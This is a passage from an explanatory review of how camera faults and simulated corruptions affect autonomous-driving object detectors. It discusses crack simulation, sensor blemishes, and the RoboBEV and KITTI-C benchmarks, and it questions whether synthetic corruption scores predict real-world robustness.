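The test images came from KITTI, a set of driving recordings made around Karlsruhe, Germany. Ceccarelli and Secci tested six detectors whose code or trained models are public. FastBox, SqueezeDet, SqueezeDet+ and a variant built on the network ResNet50 work with a single camera. DSGN and Disp R-CNN use a stereo pair, two cameras side by side, and estimate distance from the differences between their images. The single-camera detectors processed 480 images in each configuration. The stereo detectors processed 500 pairs, in which one of the two images was faulty.

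The score was AP for cars, and a box had to overlap the annotated box by at least 70% to count as correct. The table gives the lowest and highest AP over all configurations of a fault, for flat boxes in the image:

| Fault | FastBox | ResNet50 | Disp R-CNN (one faulty camera of two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 88% | 90% |
| Dirt | 78–87% | 78–88% | 89–90% |
| Broken lens | 68–87% | 60–87% | 81–90% |
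| Rain on the lens | 38–87% | 21–87% | 71–90% |
| Uncorrected colour fringes | 1–23% | 7–56% | 38–80% |

Dead pixels and banding did the least damage. The largest drop from either was in ResNet50, which fell from 88% to about 84% both with 500 dead pixels and with one of the two banding patterns. A KITTI image has roughly 466,000 pixels, so 500 dead ones are about 0.1% of it.

Most cracks also had only a mild effect. ResNet50 averaged 82% over the 16 broken-lens pictures, although the worst of them reduced it to 60%. Since AP is calculated over every car in every image, a crack that completely hides a few cars may lower the score only slightly. Scores varied much more with rain because the overlays differed in the number and size of their drops.

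When the program blurred the images by averaging over squares of 10 by 10 pixels, no detector scored above 60%, even though a person could still make out the vehicles. Flare lowered FastBox's score from 87% to 60% and SqueezeDet+'s from 89% to 57%. Several detectors still scored at least 70% despite a severe loss of sharpness.

Colour fringes had some of the most severe effects. The weaker of two strengths reduced FastBox's score to 23%, and the stronger one with added blur reduced it to 0.8%. The stereo detectors kept more of their score for flat boxes, but their 3D boxes were almost all wrong. With weak fringes in one camera, Disp R-CNN still reached 80% for flat boxes, but its AP for 3D boxes fell from 58% to 2%. The network could probably still recognise cars but no longer match the two images well enough to judge distance. Scoring only flat boxes would have missed most of this damage.

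A few faults appeared to improve detection. A black vertical line through one camera's image raised Disp R-CNN's 3D score from 58% to 63%. Most of the gains were much smaller, and Ceccarelli and Secci attribute these to chance fluctuations and rule out any systematic benefit. If so, other differences of a point or two also mean little.

These figures are mainly of historical interest because the detectors date from 2016 to 2020. The scores also do not cover pedestrians or cyclists. The newer toolkit does not yet provide replacement figures, because Possenti and colleagues illustrated the camera faults on single frames and left tests of perception networks to future work.

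### Driving with a faulty camera

Ceccarelli and Secci tested how faults affect a moving car by adding them to the camera images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The driving software received one front image of 384 by 160 pixels and the current speed. A network marked five waypoints in the image, and a controller turned them into steering, throttle and braking. The car had no other sensor that could detect an obstacle.

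The routes led straight ahead, around one turn, or through the town with several turns. The car drove each type of route 50 times with clean images and 50 times with each of 17 fault configurations, for a total of 2,700 runs and about 80 hours of simulated driving. Each run included 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians, which always started from the same positions. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination without a collision and within the time it would need at an average of 10 km/h.

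With clean images, the car collided in 4 of 150 runs, all on the longer routes. One dead pixel led to 5 collisions and banding to 6, which is almost no change. The worst results came from a black image, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens. The network did badly with blur and noise even though its training had included blurred and noisy images.

Most collisions happened in turns. The faulty image often contained enough information to avoid a vehicle directly ahead but not enough to plot a curve. On straight roads, some runs succeeded even with a black image, because the car drove forward and met no obstacle. The success rate therefore depends on the route as well as the fault. Counting only collisions also misses some failures, because in a few runs the car stopped for a vehicle on a collision course and never moved again.

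The broken-lens results show that detection scores are a poor guide to driving. Most cracks hardly affected the six detectors, but the one crack in the driving test was among the most harmful faults. The cause of this difference is uncertain because the two experiments used different networks and image sizes. One plausible reason is that a driving error changes what the camera records next. If a crack makes the car drift towards the kerb, the following images show an unfamiliar position as well as the crack, whereas a detector's error on one KITTI image does not affect the next image.

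The evidence on dead pixels is less clear. Ceccarelli and Secci describe the driving network as robust to 200 dead pixels, but later cite the collisions that occurred with this fault as proof that small visual changes affect driving. In the simulator's small images, 200 pixels are about 0.3% of the image, three times the share that 500 dead pixels take up in a KITTI image.

### Possible artefacts of the simulation

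Two of the most dramatic results in the KITTI tests may have little to do with real cameras. One concerns a missing Bayer filter. Without the filter to separate the colours, the finished picture should be roughly grey. Ceccarelli and Secci imitated this by multiplying each pixel's red, green and blue values by 0.2989, 0.5870 and 0.1140, the standard weights for converting colour to greyscale. But the conversion also requires adding the three products and using the sum for all three colours.

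The paper describes only the multiplication, which would turn a white pixel (255, 255, 255) dark green (76, 150, 29). The full conversion would leave it white. Under this fault, the single-camera detectors fell below 10% and Disp R-CNN stopped running. If the program did what the paper describes, the result shows how the detectors handle dark green images rather than a missing filter.

The other case is missing demosaicing. A raw file has about the same dimensions as the finished picture, but the simulation split every pixel into a two-by-two block with one blue, two green and one red value, doubling the image's width and height. A car between pixel columns 600 and 700 then lies between columns 1,200 and 1,400. A detector that gave its boxes in the new coordinates would score zero even if it found every car, because the annotations still refer to the original size.

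The four single-camera detectors scored 0%, and DSGN crashed. Ceccarelli and Secci say some detectors could not process the image because it was larger. Disp R-CNN still reached 89% for 2D boxes, though it also had an intact image from its other camera.

The dead pixels are also simplified. In a real camera, demosaicing would spread a dead receiver's faulty value to neighbouring pixels, probably leaving a small coloured smudge rather than a clean black dot, unless the camera corrected the fault. Possenti and colleagues likewise apply their faults after the ISP, so that the toolkit works with ordinary datasets without raw files.

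When the colour fringes became stronger, Disp R-CNN's 3D score rose from 2% to 9.09%, or 1/11. An older version of AP, which averages precision over 11 recall levels, gives this score when a network's most confident box is correct but the network finds almost nothing else. The formula therefore probably produced the apparent recovery, although the paper describes a version with 40 levels.

The strength of a simulated fault matters more than any of these details. The tests show that the fringes were worse than the cracks at the strengths chosen. They cannot establish that this fault is worse than a cracked lens in general, because nobody measured how strong the fringes of a real vehicle camera are when its ISP fails to correct them. Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated their severity levels against damaged sensors either, and they advise reading results as evidence of sensitivity to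 a fault, not as safety figures. Corruption benchmarks use standard severity scales, but a shared scale does not by itself make a simulated fault realistic.

### Fractured glass

In *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras* (2026), Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari modelled how glass breaks to try to make simulated cracks more realistic, and photographed scenes through real broken glass. Their longer version of the study, *Generating camera failures as a class of physics-based adversarial examples* (2024), describes both experiments in detail.

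In a laboratory, the researchers broke sheets of tempered glass with a small hammer and clamped them in front of a camera that faced a parked vehicle. Even light scratches were visible, and heavy fractures could blur almost the whole image. The cracks looked soft and blurred when the camera focused on the vehicle, but sharp against a blurred background when it focused at a short distance.

For the outdoor experiment, they placed a small camera on a dashboard behind a coin-sized crack in the windscreen and ran the detector YOLOv8 on the video. The network missed a passing vehicle in most frames, and almost every frame contained a false detection, including one when no object was present. It detected a pedestrian only occasionally and once labelled the person a surfboard. In another frame, its confidence that a car was present was 0.92 with the crack and 0.75 without it, perhaps because the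 crack gave the car a clearer edge. Such evidence from real damaged glass is rare, but this experiment covers one crack and a few passes, and the researchers give no AP for it.

The simulation produces crack patterns in larger numbers. It scatters 10,000 points at random over a flat surface and connects them into a mesh of triangles. An impact at a random point and in a random direction then creates stress, and the glass fractures if

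σ_V > σ_C / S

where σ_V is the stress at the impact point, σ_C is the critical stress of the glass and S is a safety factor. The stress passed on to a neighbouring point depends on the angle θ between the impact direction and the line to that point:

stress at neighbour = σ_V × cos θ

A neighbouring point along the impact direction receives the full stress, and one at 60 degrees to it receives half. The program follows the edges with the greatest stress and repeats the calculation from each new point until the stress falls to a threshold. It then connects the stressed points with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines that links them all. The final crack pattern combines this tree with the paths of greatest stress.

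A rendering step makes the pattern look like glass by treating each crack as a tiny mirror whose brightness depends on the angle at which light strikes it. The program also blurs the cracks before adding them to the image, because a camera focused on the road does not bring the glass directly in front of it into focus. The whole process takes about 1.6 seconds, compared with about 20 hours for a detailed simulation with existing software.

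For comparison, the researchers collected 65 pictures of broken glass from a stock-image website and used shifts, flips and crops to turn them into 10,000. They laid these and 10,000 simulated patterns over images from KITTI and from BDD100K, another driving dataset. They scored only objects in the cracked region, so that the undamaged parts of an image could not hide the effect. The table gives AP at a required overlap of 50%:

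| Dataset and detector | Class | Clean | Photographed cracks | Simulated cracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Pedestrian | 25.6% | 69.7% | 17.8% |
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Truck | 12.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Car | 59.0% | 50.7% | 57.7% |
| BDD100K, PVTv2 | Pedestrian | 66.5% | 54.3% | 26.0% |
| BDD100K, PVTv2 | Truck | 62.0% | 52.8% | 52.0% |
| BDD100K, PVTv2 | Car | 80.4% | 70.1% | 56.8% |

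Most scores fell, and the simulated cracks lowered the score for pedestrians on BDD100K by 40 points. But photographed cracks nearly tripled the AP for pedestrians on KITTI. Prabhakar and colleagues relate this to the car whose edge became clearer behind the windscreen crack. Broken glass seems unlikely to make pedestrians so much easier to detect in general. Another possible explanation is that the score for clean images covers all pedestrians, while the score for cracked images covers only those behind a crack.

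Small samples could also distort the results. In the longer version, Prabhakar and colleagues added tests with crack patterns generated by a neural network. With these, the AP for trucks on KITTI was 33.33% at every required overlap, a figure that could easily arise from a handful of trucks. Scores on KITTI are low even for clean images, probably because the detector had not been trained on that dataset.

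Prabhakar and colleagues argue that their simulated cracks resemble photographed ones. They compared the two sets of patterns using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The result is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.36 for simulated and photographed cracks, against 2.43 for KITTI images and pictures of cats. However, street scenes and cats are so different that scoring well below them is weak evidence of realism, and similar image statistics do not guarantee similar effects on a detector. On BDD100K, the simulated cracks lowered the pedestrian score more than three times as much as the photographed ones. The model's force and breaking threshold are also in arbitrary units that do not correspond to a particular stone, speed or type of glass. The model therefore produces cracks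 with a plausible shape but does not show how severe a typical crack is.

### Dust on the image sensor

A camera can have a defect before it is ever fitted to a car. Particles in a factory may settle on the image sensor and cast a permanent shadow, called a blemish. Augustine, Schwab and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving*, asked how large and dark a blemish must be before the manufacturer should scrap the camera. Several of them worked for Valeo, a supplier of vehicle cameras. They modelled the shadow with the function

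f(x, y) = Q × exp(−[((x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²) / 2]^P)

Here f is the share of brightness lost at a pixel, (x₀, y₀) is the centre of the blemish and Q is the loss at its darkest point. P controls how sharp the edge is. P = 1 gives a soft bell-shaped shadow, and a large P gives a dark disc with a sharp border. The modelled brightness profile did not differ significantly from that of a real blemish, but the comparison involved only one example.

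The researchers then trained the detector YOLOv5 on clean BDD100K images and placed a blemish on every object in the test images. Blemishes up to 10 pixels wide had no noticeable effect. Blemishes 50 pixels wide with 90% darkness raised the share of missed objects by 12.8 percentage points. The detector already missed 31% of cars in clean images, so an increase of this size would mean missing about 43% of them.

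The increase came mainly from small, usually distant objects. For the largest quarter of objects, it was no more than one point. This is partly because a dark blemish can cover a small object completely, leaving little information for any detector to use. A disc 50 pixels wide covers about 1,960 pixels, while the smallest quarter of objects each occupied 304 pixels or fewer.

Blemishes rarely line up with objects this closely. When Augustine and colleagues scattered them at random over 1% of the image, the share of missed objects rose by at most 1.2 percentage points. They identified a diameter of about 20 pixels as critical in the worst case, but left the acceptable limit to manufacturers, who know how often such particles occur. They tested single frames, but on the road a blemish stays at the same place in the image, so it could hide a distant pedestrian for many frames in a row.

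### Several faults at once

Most of these tests add one fault at a time, but a car in winter may have a dirty camera behind a scratched windscreen. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2022) classifies 30 influences that degrade camera data. It tests two of them, an obstructed view and distortion by the windscreen, separately and together. The combined loss of detection performance was not the sum of the separate losses, so testers cannot calculate it from single-fault results.

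One fault can also cause another. In an example from Possenti and colleagues, a small crack lets moisture into the lens, and the condensation and broken glass both scatter light. Their toolkit includes this combination and two others for cameras. Otherwise it applies at most one fault to each frame, so it doesn't cover most pairs of faults.

Measurements on real sensors could show which combinations of faults occur and how strong they are. TechWorks' *Report on noise factor analysis* (2026) analyses data from winter test campaigns with several types of sensor and describes new laboratory methods for testing noise factors. Researchers could use such data to calibrate simulated faults, which are not yet calibrated.

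## How do corruption benchmarks measure robustness?

A corruption benchmark measures how much worse a network scores on degraded input than on clean data. Testers apply a fixed list of corruptions, at set severities, to a labelled test set and run the network on it without retraining. Most corruptions, such as simulated fog, don't change where objects are, so the existing annotations remain valid and nobody has to label new recordings. In one such benchmark, 22 camera-based detectors kept between 46% and 71% of their clean score on average. Figures like these are better for ranking networks than for predicting how well one of them will work in real fog or with a broken camera.

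### From photographs to driving scenes

The method comes from image classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a degraded copy of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It contains 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five severities. They defined corruption robustness as a classifier's expected accuracy when each corruption occurs as often as it does in the real world:

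corruption robustness = Σ P(c) × A(c)

Here P(c) is the frequency of corruption c, and A(c) is the accuracy on images with that corruption. The benchmark's own score weights all 15 types equally, however common they are.

Hendrycks and Dietterich used ImageNet-C to test whether newer classifiers had become more robust or only more accurate. AlexNet, from 2012, misclassified 43.5% of clean images, and the later ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9%. On corrupted images, ResNet-50's error rate was on average 77% of AlexNet's, but its increase in errors from clean to corrupted images was 105% of AlexNet's. ResNet-50 therefore made fewer errors on corrupted images because it was more accurate overall, rather than more robust. Some larger networks improved on both measures. For ResNeXt-101, the two figures were 62% and 80%.

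Driving requires a different set of corruptions. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) considered many of the corruptions in earlier benchmarks unrealistic for vehicles. Photograph classifiers also have no LiDAR or second camera that could fail. So several groups built benchmarks on driving datasets in 2023, and researchers still use them. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) tests a new detector on corruptions from two of these benchmarks, RoboBEV and Robo3D. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses Dong and colleagues' 27 corruptions.

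### Corruption error and resilience rate

*RoboBEV* (2023) introduced a benchmark for detectors that combine several cameras in a bird's-eye view. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, describe its extended version, which has two robustness scores based on NDS. Corruption error (CE) compares a network with a baseline network on the same corrupted data:

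CEᵢ = Σₗ (1 − NDSᵢₗ) / Σₗ (1 − baseline NDSᵢₗ)

Resilience rate (RR) compares a network with its own clean score:

RRᵢ = Σₗ NDSᵢₗ / (3 × clean NDS)

In both formulas, i is the corruption and l is one of three severity levels. Averaging over all corruptions gives the mean corruption error (mCE), for which lower is better, and the mean resilience rate (mRR), for which higher is better. The baseline is the detector DETR3D, so its mCE is 100% by definition.

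Suppose that a network has a clean NDS of 0.50 and that fog lowers it to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 at the three severities. Its resilience rate is 0.90 / 1.50, or 60%. If the baseline scores 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25 in the same fog, the network's corruption error is

(0.60 + 0.70 + 0.80) / (0.55 + 0.65 + 0.75) = 2.10 / 1.95 ≈ 108%

The network is slightly worse than the baseline in fog. But if the baseline has a clean NDS of 0.70, its resilience rate is only 1.05 / 2.10, or 50%. The baseline then ranks first on corruption error because it performs better in fog, but the other network ranks first on resilience rate because it loses a smaller share of its clean score.

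Corruption error is more useful to a developer choosing a detector for a foggy region, because it reflects how well the detector performs in fog. Resilience rate is more useful for finding out whether a design is sensitive to a corruption, but it favours networks that score poorly on clean data. The detector with the highest mean resilience rate in RoboBEV, 77%, has a clean nuScenes Detection Score of only 0.26 and a mean corruption error of 114%.

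Corruption error can also understate a severe failure. On darkened images, the smaller version of the detector BEVerse keeps 12.7% of its clean score, which leaves it with an NDS of about 0.06, while DETR3D scores about 0.28. The formula divides BEVerse's distance from a perfect score by DETR3D's, so BEVerse's corruption error is 0.94 / 0.72, or 130%. A detector that found nothing would get 139%.

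### Missing cameras in RoboBEV

Xie and colleagues applied eight corruptions at three severities to the 36,114 validation images of nuScenes, which produced 866,736 corrupted images. Brightness, Dark, Fog and Snow change the light or weather. Motion Blur smears the image, and Color Quant reduces the number of colour levels. Camera Crash and Frame Lost remove whole images. The researchers tested 33 networks, 30 of which use only cameras.

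Camera Crash removes the images of two, four or five of the six cameras, depending on the severity, and the same cameras stay dark throughout. Frame Lost removes each camera's image independently at each moment, with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6, so both corruptions remove the same share of images on average. Camera Crash always leaves at least one camera working. At the highest severity of Frame Lost, all six images are missing about a third of the time, or (5/6)⁶. However, a network that uses earlier frames may still have an image of an object from shortly before the loss.

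The table shows the results for some of the detectors. The last three columns give the resilience rate for a single corruption.

| Detector | Clean NDS | mCE | mRR | Camera Crash | Frame Lost | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 100% | 71% | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| PolarFormer (ResNet version) | 0.460 | 96% | 71% | 68% | 61% | 56% |
| BEVFormer (base) | 0.517 | 98% | 60% | 61% | 58% | 49% |
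| Sparse4D | 0.544 | 100% | 55% | 53% | 48% | 46% |
| BEVDet | 0.388 | 114% | 53% | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| BEVDet with pre-training | 0.378 | 113% | 56% | 65% | 52% | 37% |
| BEVerse (smaller version) | 0.467 | 111% | 49% | 68% | 65% | 13% |
| SOLOFusion, short memory | 0.391 | 109% | 61% | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| SOLOFusion, combined memory | 0.538 | 93% | 65% | 71% | 64% | 49% |

Sparse4D has the highest clean score, 0.12 above DETR3D's, but both detectors score about 0.29 under Camera Crash. A developer who compared only clean scores would miss that Sparse4D loses this advantage when cameras fail.

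A resilience rate of 68% under Camera Crash overstates how well a network still detects objects, because the accuracy terms in NDS cover only the objects that the network finds. Averaged over the three severities, 61% of the images are missing. If DETR3D's mAP fell by the same percentage and everything else stayed the same, its NDS would still be 75% of its clean value. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because no network can detect an object that only a dead camera would have seen.

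Memory of earlier frames helps in some designs. SOLOFusion keeps 65% of its score under Camera Crash with either short or long memory alone, and 71% with both, the highest resilience rate of any detector. In a separate test with BEVFormer, errors in the network's internal features accumulated over successive corrupted frames, but they remained smaller with memory than without it. However, Sparse4D also uses earlier frames and has the lowest resilience rate in the comparison for both Camera Crash and Frame Lost.

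### Pre-training and depth estimation

Pre-training means training a network on another task or dataset before training it for its final task. Xie and colleagues compared two versions of BEVDet, one of which started from the parameters of an existing single-camera 3D detector. Pre-training raised BEVDet's resilience rate from 66% to 80% for Color Quant, from 58% to 69% for Motion Blur and from 29% to 37% for Dark. But the rate fell from 64% to 55% for Fog, and slightly for Camera Crash and Frame Lost.

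M-BEV pre-training, which prepares a detector for missing input by hiding parts of the input, helped with missing cameras. It raised the detector PETR's NDS from 0.235 to 0.276 under Camera Crash and from 0.234 to 0.272 under Frame Lost.

Robustness also appears to depend on how a detector transfers image features to the bird's-eye view. BEVDet, BEVDepth and BEVerse estimate the depth of each pixel and use it to place the features, so a wrong depth puts a feature in the wrong place. DETR3D, BEVFormer and PETR do not estimate depth explicitly. They start from possible objects in 3D space and collect the matching features from the images. Under the Snow corruption, BEVDepth keeps only 21% of its clean score, compared with 45% for DETR3D. Xie and colleagues also measured how much each corruption changed BEVDepth's depth estimates. Snow and Dark changed them the most and also lowered its detection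 score the most.

The benchmark study concludes that depth-free designs are more robust. The link between depth errors and lost detections supports this, but the comparison between designs did not control for image size or pre-training. Most of the depth-based detectors used images of 704 by 256 pixels and had no pre-training, while many depth-free ones used the full 1600 by 900 pixels and had been pre-trained. PETR without pre-training kept 61% of its clean score, more than the pre-trained BEVDet at 56%, so pre-training alone does not explain the gap, though image size might.

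The backbone, the part of the network that extracts image features, also affects robustness. A version of BEVDet with a Swin Transformer backbone kept 12% of its score on dark images, while a version with a ResNet backbone kept 29%. BEVerse also uses a Swin Transformer, which may explain why its score collapsed on dark images.

### KITTI-C and the datasets called nuScenes-C

Dong and colleagues cover LiDAR as well as cameras. Their 27 corruptions fall into five groups: weather, sensor noise and loss, motion, changes to individual objects, and misalignment between sensors. Each has five severities. The researchers applied them to three driving datasets, which produced KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, and evaluated 11, 10 and 3 detectors on them. KITTI-C has only 24 of the corruptions because KITTI lacks the data needed for the others. Instead of a resilience rate, they report the relative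 corruption error, the share of the clean score that is lost:

RCE = (clean score − average corrupted score) / clean score

A network that keeps 60% of its score therefore has an RCE of 40%. The table shows mAP for five detectors on their version of nuScenes-C:

| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Average over corruptions | Worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | Cameras | 34.7% | 18.6% | 5.1% (snow) |
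| BEVFormer | Cameras | 41.7% | 22.8% | 5.7% (snow) |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 59.3% | 49.8% | 11.0% (motion compensation) |
| TransFusion | Both | 66.4% | 58.7% | 9.0% (motion compensation) |
| BEVFusion | Both | 68.5% | 61.0% | 27.2% (narrowed LiDAR view) |

Motion compensation is a software correction for the car's movement during each LiDAR rotation. Without it, points from the beginning and end of a rotation would not line up. The corruption adds small errors to this correction, which distorts the whole point cloud. Researchers had hardly examined such faults before this study, but the faults reduced the performance of LiDAR detectors more than rain or snow did.

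The camera detectors lost about 45% of their mAP on average, and CenterPoint lost 16%. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that reliable detection needs LiDAR, at least until camera detectors become more robust. They also caution that the averages for different types of detector are not directly comparable. CenterPoint's average covers 21 corruptions, including several mild disturbances of the points on single objects, while BEVFormer's covers 12, three of which are strong image noise. Choosing different corruptions could widen or narrow the gap between the two detectors.

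Readers who compare results also have to check which dataset a paper means. At least three different datasets have the name nuScenes-C:

| Origin | Corrupted sensors | Corruptions | Severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Camera and LiDAR | 27 | 5 |
| RoboBEV | Camera | 8 | 3 |
| Robo3D | LiDAR | 8 | 3 |

All three benchmarks include fog and snow but simulate them differently or for different sensors. BEVFormer's NDS in fog is 0.41 in RoboBEV's version and 0.45 in the version by Dong and colleagues, although its clean score is the same in both. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also uses the name KITTI-C for a separate LiDAR dataset.

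Kong and colleagues tested 34 LiDAR networks, some of which detect objects while others assign a class to every point. Several of their corruptions follow physical models. In fog, for example, the strength of the returning laser pulse falls from p to

p × e^(−2αd)

where d is the distance to the object and α describes how strongly the fog weakens light. The factor of 2 is there because the pulse passes through the fog twice. With α = 0.01 per metre, an object 50 metres away returns 37% of the usual signal. Other corruptions remove whole laser beams, imitate interference from another car's LiDAR, or thin out the points to resemble a cheaper sensor. Several recent networks that led the standard rankings for labelling points turned out to be less robust than the older baseline network.

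*Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to networks that draw lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings on a map. It tested 31 networks on 29 corruptions, 13 of which affect systems that combine cameras and LiDAR. Snow lowered the scores of camera-based networks the most because it covers the markings they are supposed to find. A person might not see the markings either, so a low score in heavy snow does not necessarily reflect a weakness in the network.

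### Answers without an image

Some developers now use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in words, to describe traffic scenes or suggest driving decisions. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these models with 15 image corruptions, using DriveBench, a set of 20,498 question-and-answer pairs about traffic scenes. Most models scored almost the same with corrupted images as with clean ones, while people who took part of the same test did much worse with corrupted ones.

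To find out why, the researchers replaced the images with black ones. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how an object is moving. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing gives about 33%.

| Model | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
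| Qwen2-VL (72 billion parameters) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |

People scored 93.3% on the clean images. GPT-4o has a resilience rate of 101% here, but only because its accuracy did not depend on the image. The questions state which camera recorded an object and where it appears in the picture, and a model can often guess the movement from that. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" under every corruption. In the original data behind the test, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own movement. The researchers rebalanced the data, but some clues evidently remained.

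Without any image, GPT-4o kept about 95% of its score on open-ended questions about what would happen next and what the car should do. Another language model graded these answers and gave credit for plausible explanations. The tested models could earn points with general advice such as keeping a safe distance.

When a question mentioned the corruption, many models became more cautious, and some replied that they could not determine an object's movement because the camera had crashed. This lowered GPT-4o's accuracy for crashed cameras by 13 percentage points because the scoring counts such replies as wrong, although they would be the safer response for a car. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results do not describe current models. The black-image test remains useful for any model, because a high resilience rate indicates robustness only if the model was using the image.

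### Weaknesses hidden by the average

A mean over many corruptions can hide a severe weakness. CenterPoint keeps 84% of its clean mAP on average but only 19% when motion compensation is faulty. A vehicle with that fault would miss most objects around it, however well its detector handled the other 20 corruptions. Averaging over severities has a similar effect, because a detector that fails suddenly at the highest severity can have the same mean as one that declines gradually.

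Equal weights are also hard to justify, because corruptions differ in how common and how dangerous they are. The benchmarks include no data on either, so mCE and mRR do not estimate risk.

These objections apply more to relying on a single number than to the tests themselves. Researchers usually publish the score for every corruption, so a safety engineer can look for the lowest one. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst score over all corruptions at a given severity as a separate measure, which reveals a collapse that a mean would hide. But even a separate mAP or NDS for each corruption does not show where the missed objects are.

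### Robustness and clean accuracy

Accuracy on clean data partly predicts robustness, which limits what a corruption benchmark adds to an ordinary test. Dong and colleagues found that detectors with higher clean scores generally had higher corrupted scores, and Xie and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between clean NDS and mCE in RoboBEV.

Part of this relationship follows from the formula. Suppose two detectors each lose 40% of their score, one falling from 0.50 to 0.30 and the other from 0.40 to 0.24. The first has a corruption error of (1 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.24), or 92%, relative to the second, although both are equally sensitive to the corruption.

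The relationship also has large exceptions. BEVerse and PolarFormer have almost the same clean NDS, at 0.467 and 0.460, but under corruption BEVerse keeps 49% of it on average and PolarFormer 71%. Among the map networks that combine cameras and LiDAR, HIMap is more accurate than MapTR on clean data, with an mAP of 74.3% compared with 62.5%, but it is less robust. When sensors fail, HIMap keeps 42% of its score and MapTR 57%, and HIMap's corruption error is also worse, at 111% compared with 100%.

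### Simulated and real degradation

Corruption benchmarks are useful only if results on simulated damage carry over to real damage. The most direct test so far used semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Agnihotri and colleagues tested networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images recorded in good conditions. They measured each network's accuracy on Cityscapes images altered with the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C, and on ACDC, a set of real street images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The table shows the correlation between the two sets of scores across networks, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

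| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones for comparing networks. The results for single conditions are less encouraging. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, which suggests that a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it tests. The overall correlation between simulated and real scores may also partly reflect general quality, since a better network tends to score higher on every set of images. The correlation also shows only how similarly the networks rank, not how much performance they lose. Every network could score twice as high in real snow as in simulated snow, and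 the correlation would still be perfect.

Simulated corruptions can badly misestimate how much accuracy a detector loses in real conditions. Dong and colleagues compared their simulated weather with real weather in nuScenes and judged the results consistent. The LiDAR detector CenterPoint had an mAP of 56% in simulated rain and 54% in real rain. The camera-based BEVFormer scored 25% in simulated rain but 44% in real rain, slightly more than its 41% in sunny scenes. The camera detectors still ranked in almost the same order in simulated and real rain.

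Real recordings are also an imperfect measure of robustness. CenterPoint's mAP fell from 57% by day to 31% at night, even though LiDAR supplies its own light, so the night scenes must differ in other ways, such as the types of object that appear. A simulated corruption avoids this problem because it changes the image but not the scene. The two kinds of test therefore work best together. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), for example, uses three weather corruptions from KITTI-C and the DENSE dataset, which contains real fog recorded in northern Europe and fog produced in a chamber.

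Xie and colleagues offer two further arguments for the realism of RoboBEV. One is that pixel values in their corrupted images are distributed much as they are in images of real bad weather. This is weak support, because they also found that Motion Blur barely changes the distribution but greatly reduces detection scores. The other is that training on the simulated corruptions raised a detector's NDS at night from 0.085 to 0.125, when its other training images were all taken in daytime. The simulation evidently had something in common with real darkness, but the detector still scored far below its daytime NDS of 0.39.

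These comparisons cover only weather and light, not cracked lenses, sensor defects or failed image processing. The fault simulations described earlier also lack calibration for these faults. A missing image is easier to simulate, so Camera Crash may be one of the more realistic corruptions, though it does not cover a camera that freezes and keeps sending its last frame.

### Training for the test

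Once a benchmark's corruptions are public, developers can train networks on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich warned that this would lead researchers to overestimate robustness, because ImageNet-C is meant to test networks on corruptions they have not seen. They asked researchers to disclose any such training and supplied four extra corruptions for development, so that the 15 in the main test could stay new to the networks.

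In the RoboBEV study, Xie and colleagues trained BEVFormer on the benchmark's corruptions, which raised its mRR from 60% to 74% and hardly changed its clean score. Its NDS doubled from 0.19 to 0.38 in simulated snow, but rose only from 0.315 to 0.327 under the Camera Crash corruption. They advise against training on these corruptions when the benchmark is used to compare designs. A manufacturer has good reason to train on known faults, but then needs to test on different ones.

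## What happens when one of several sensors fails?

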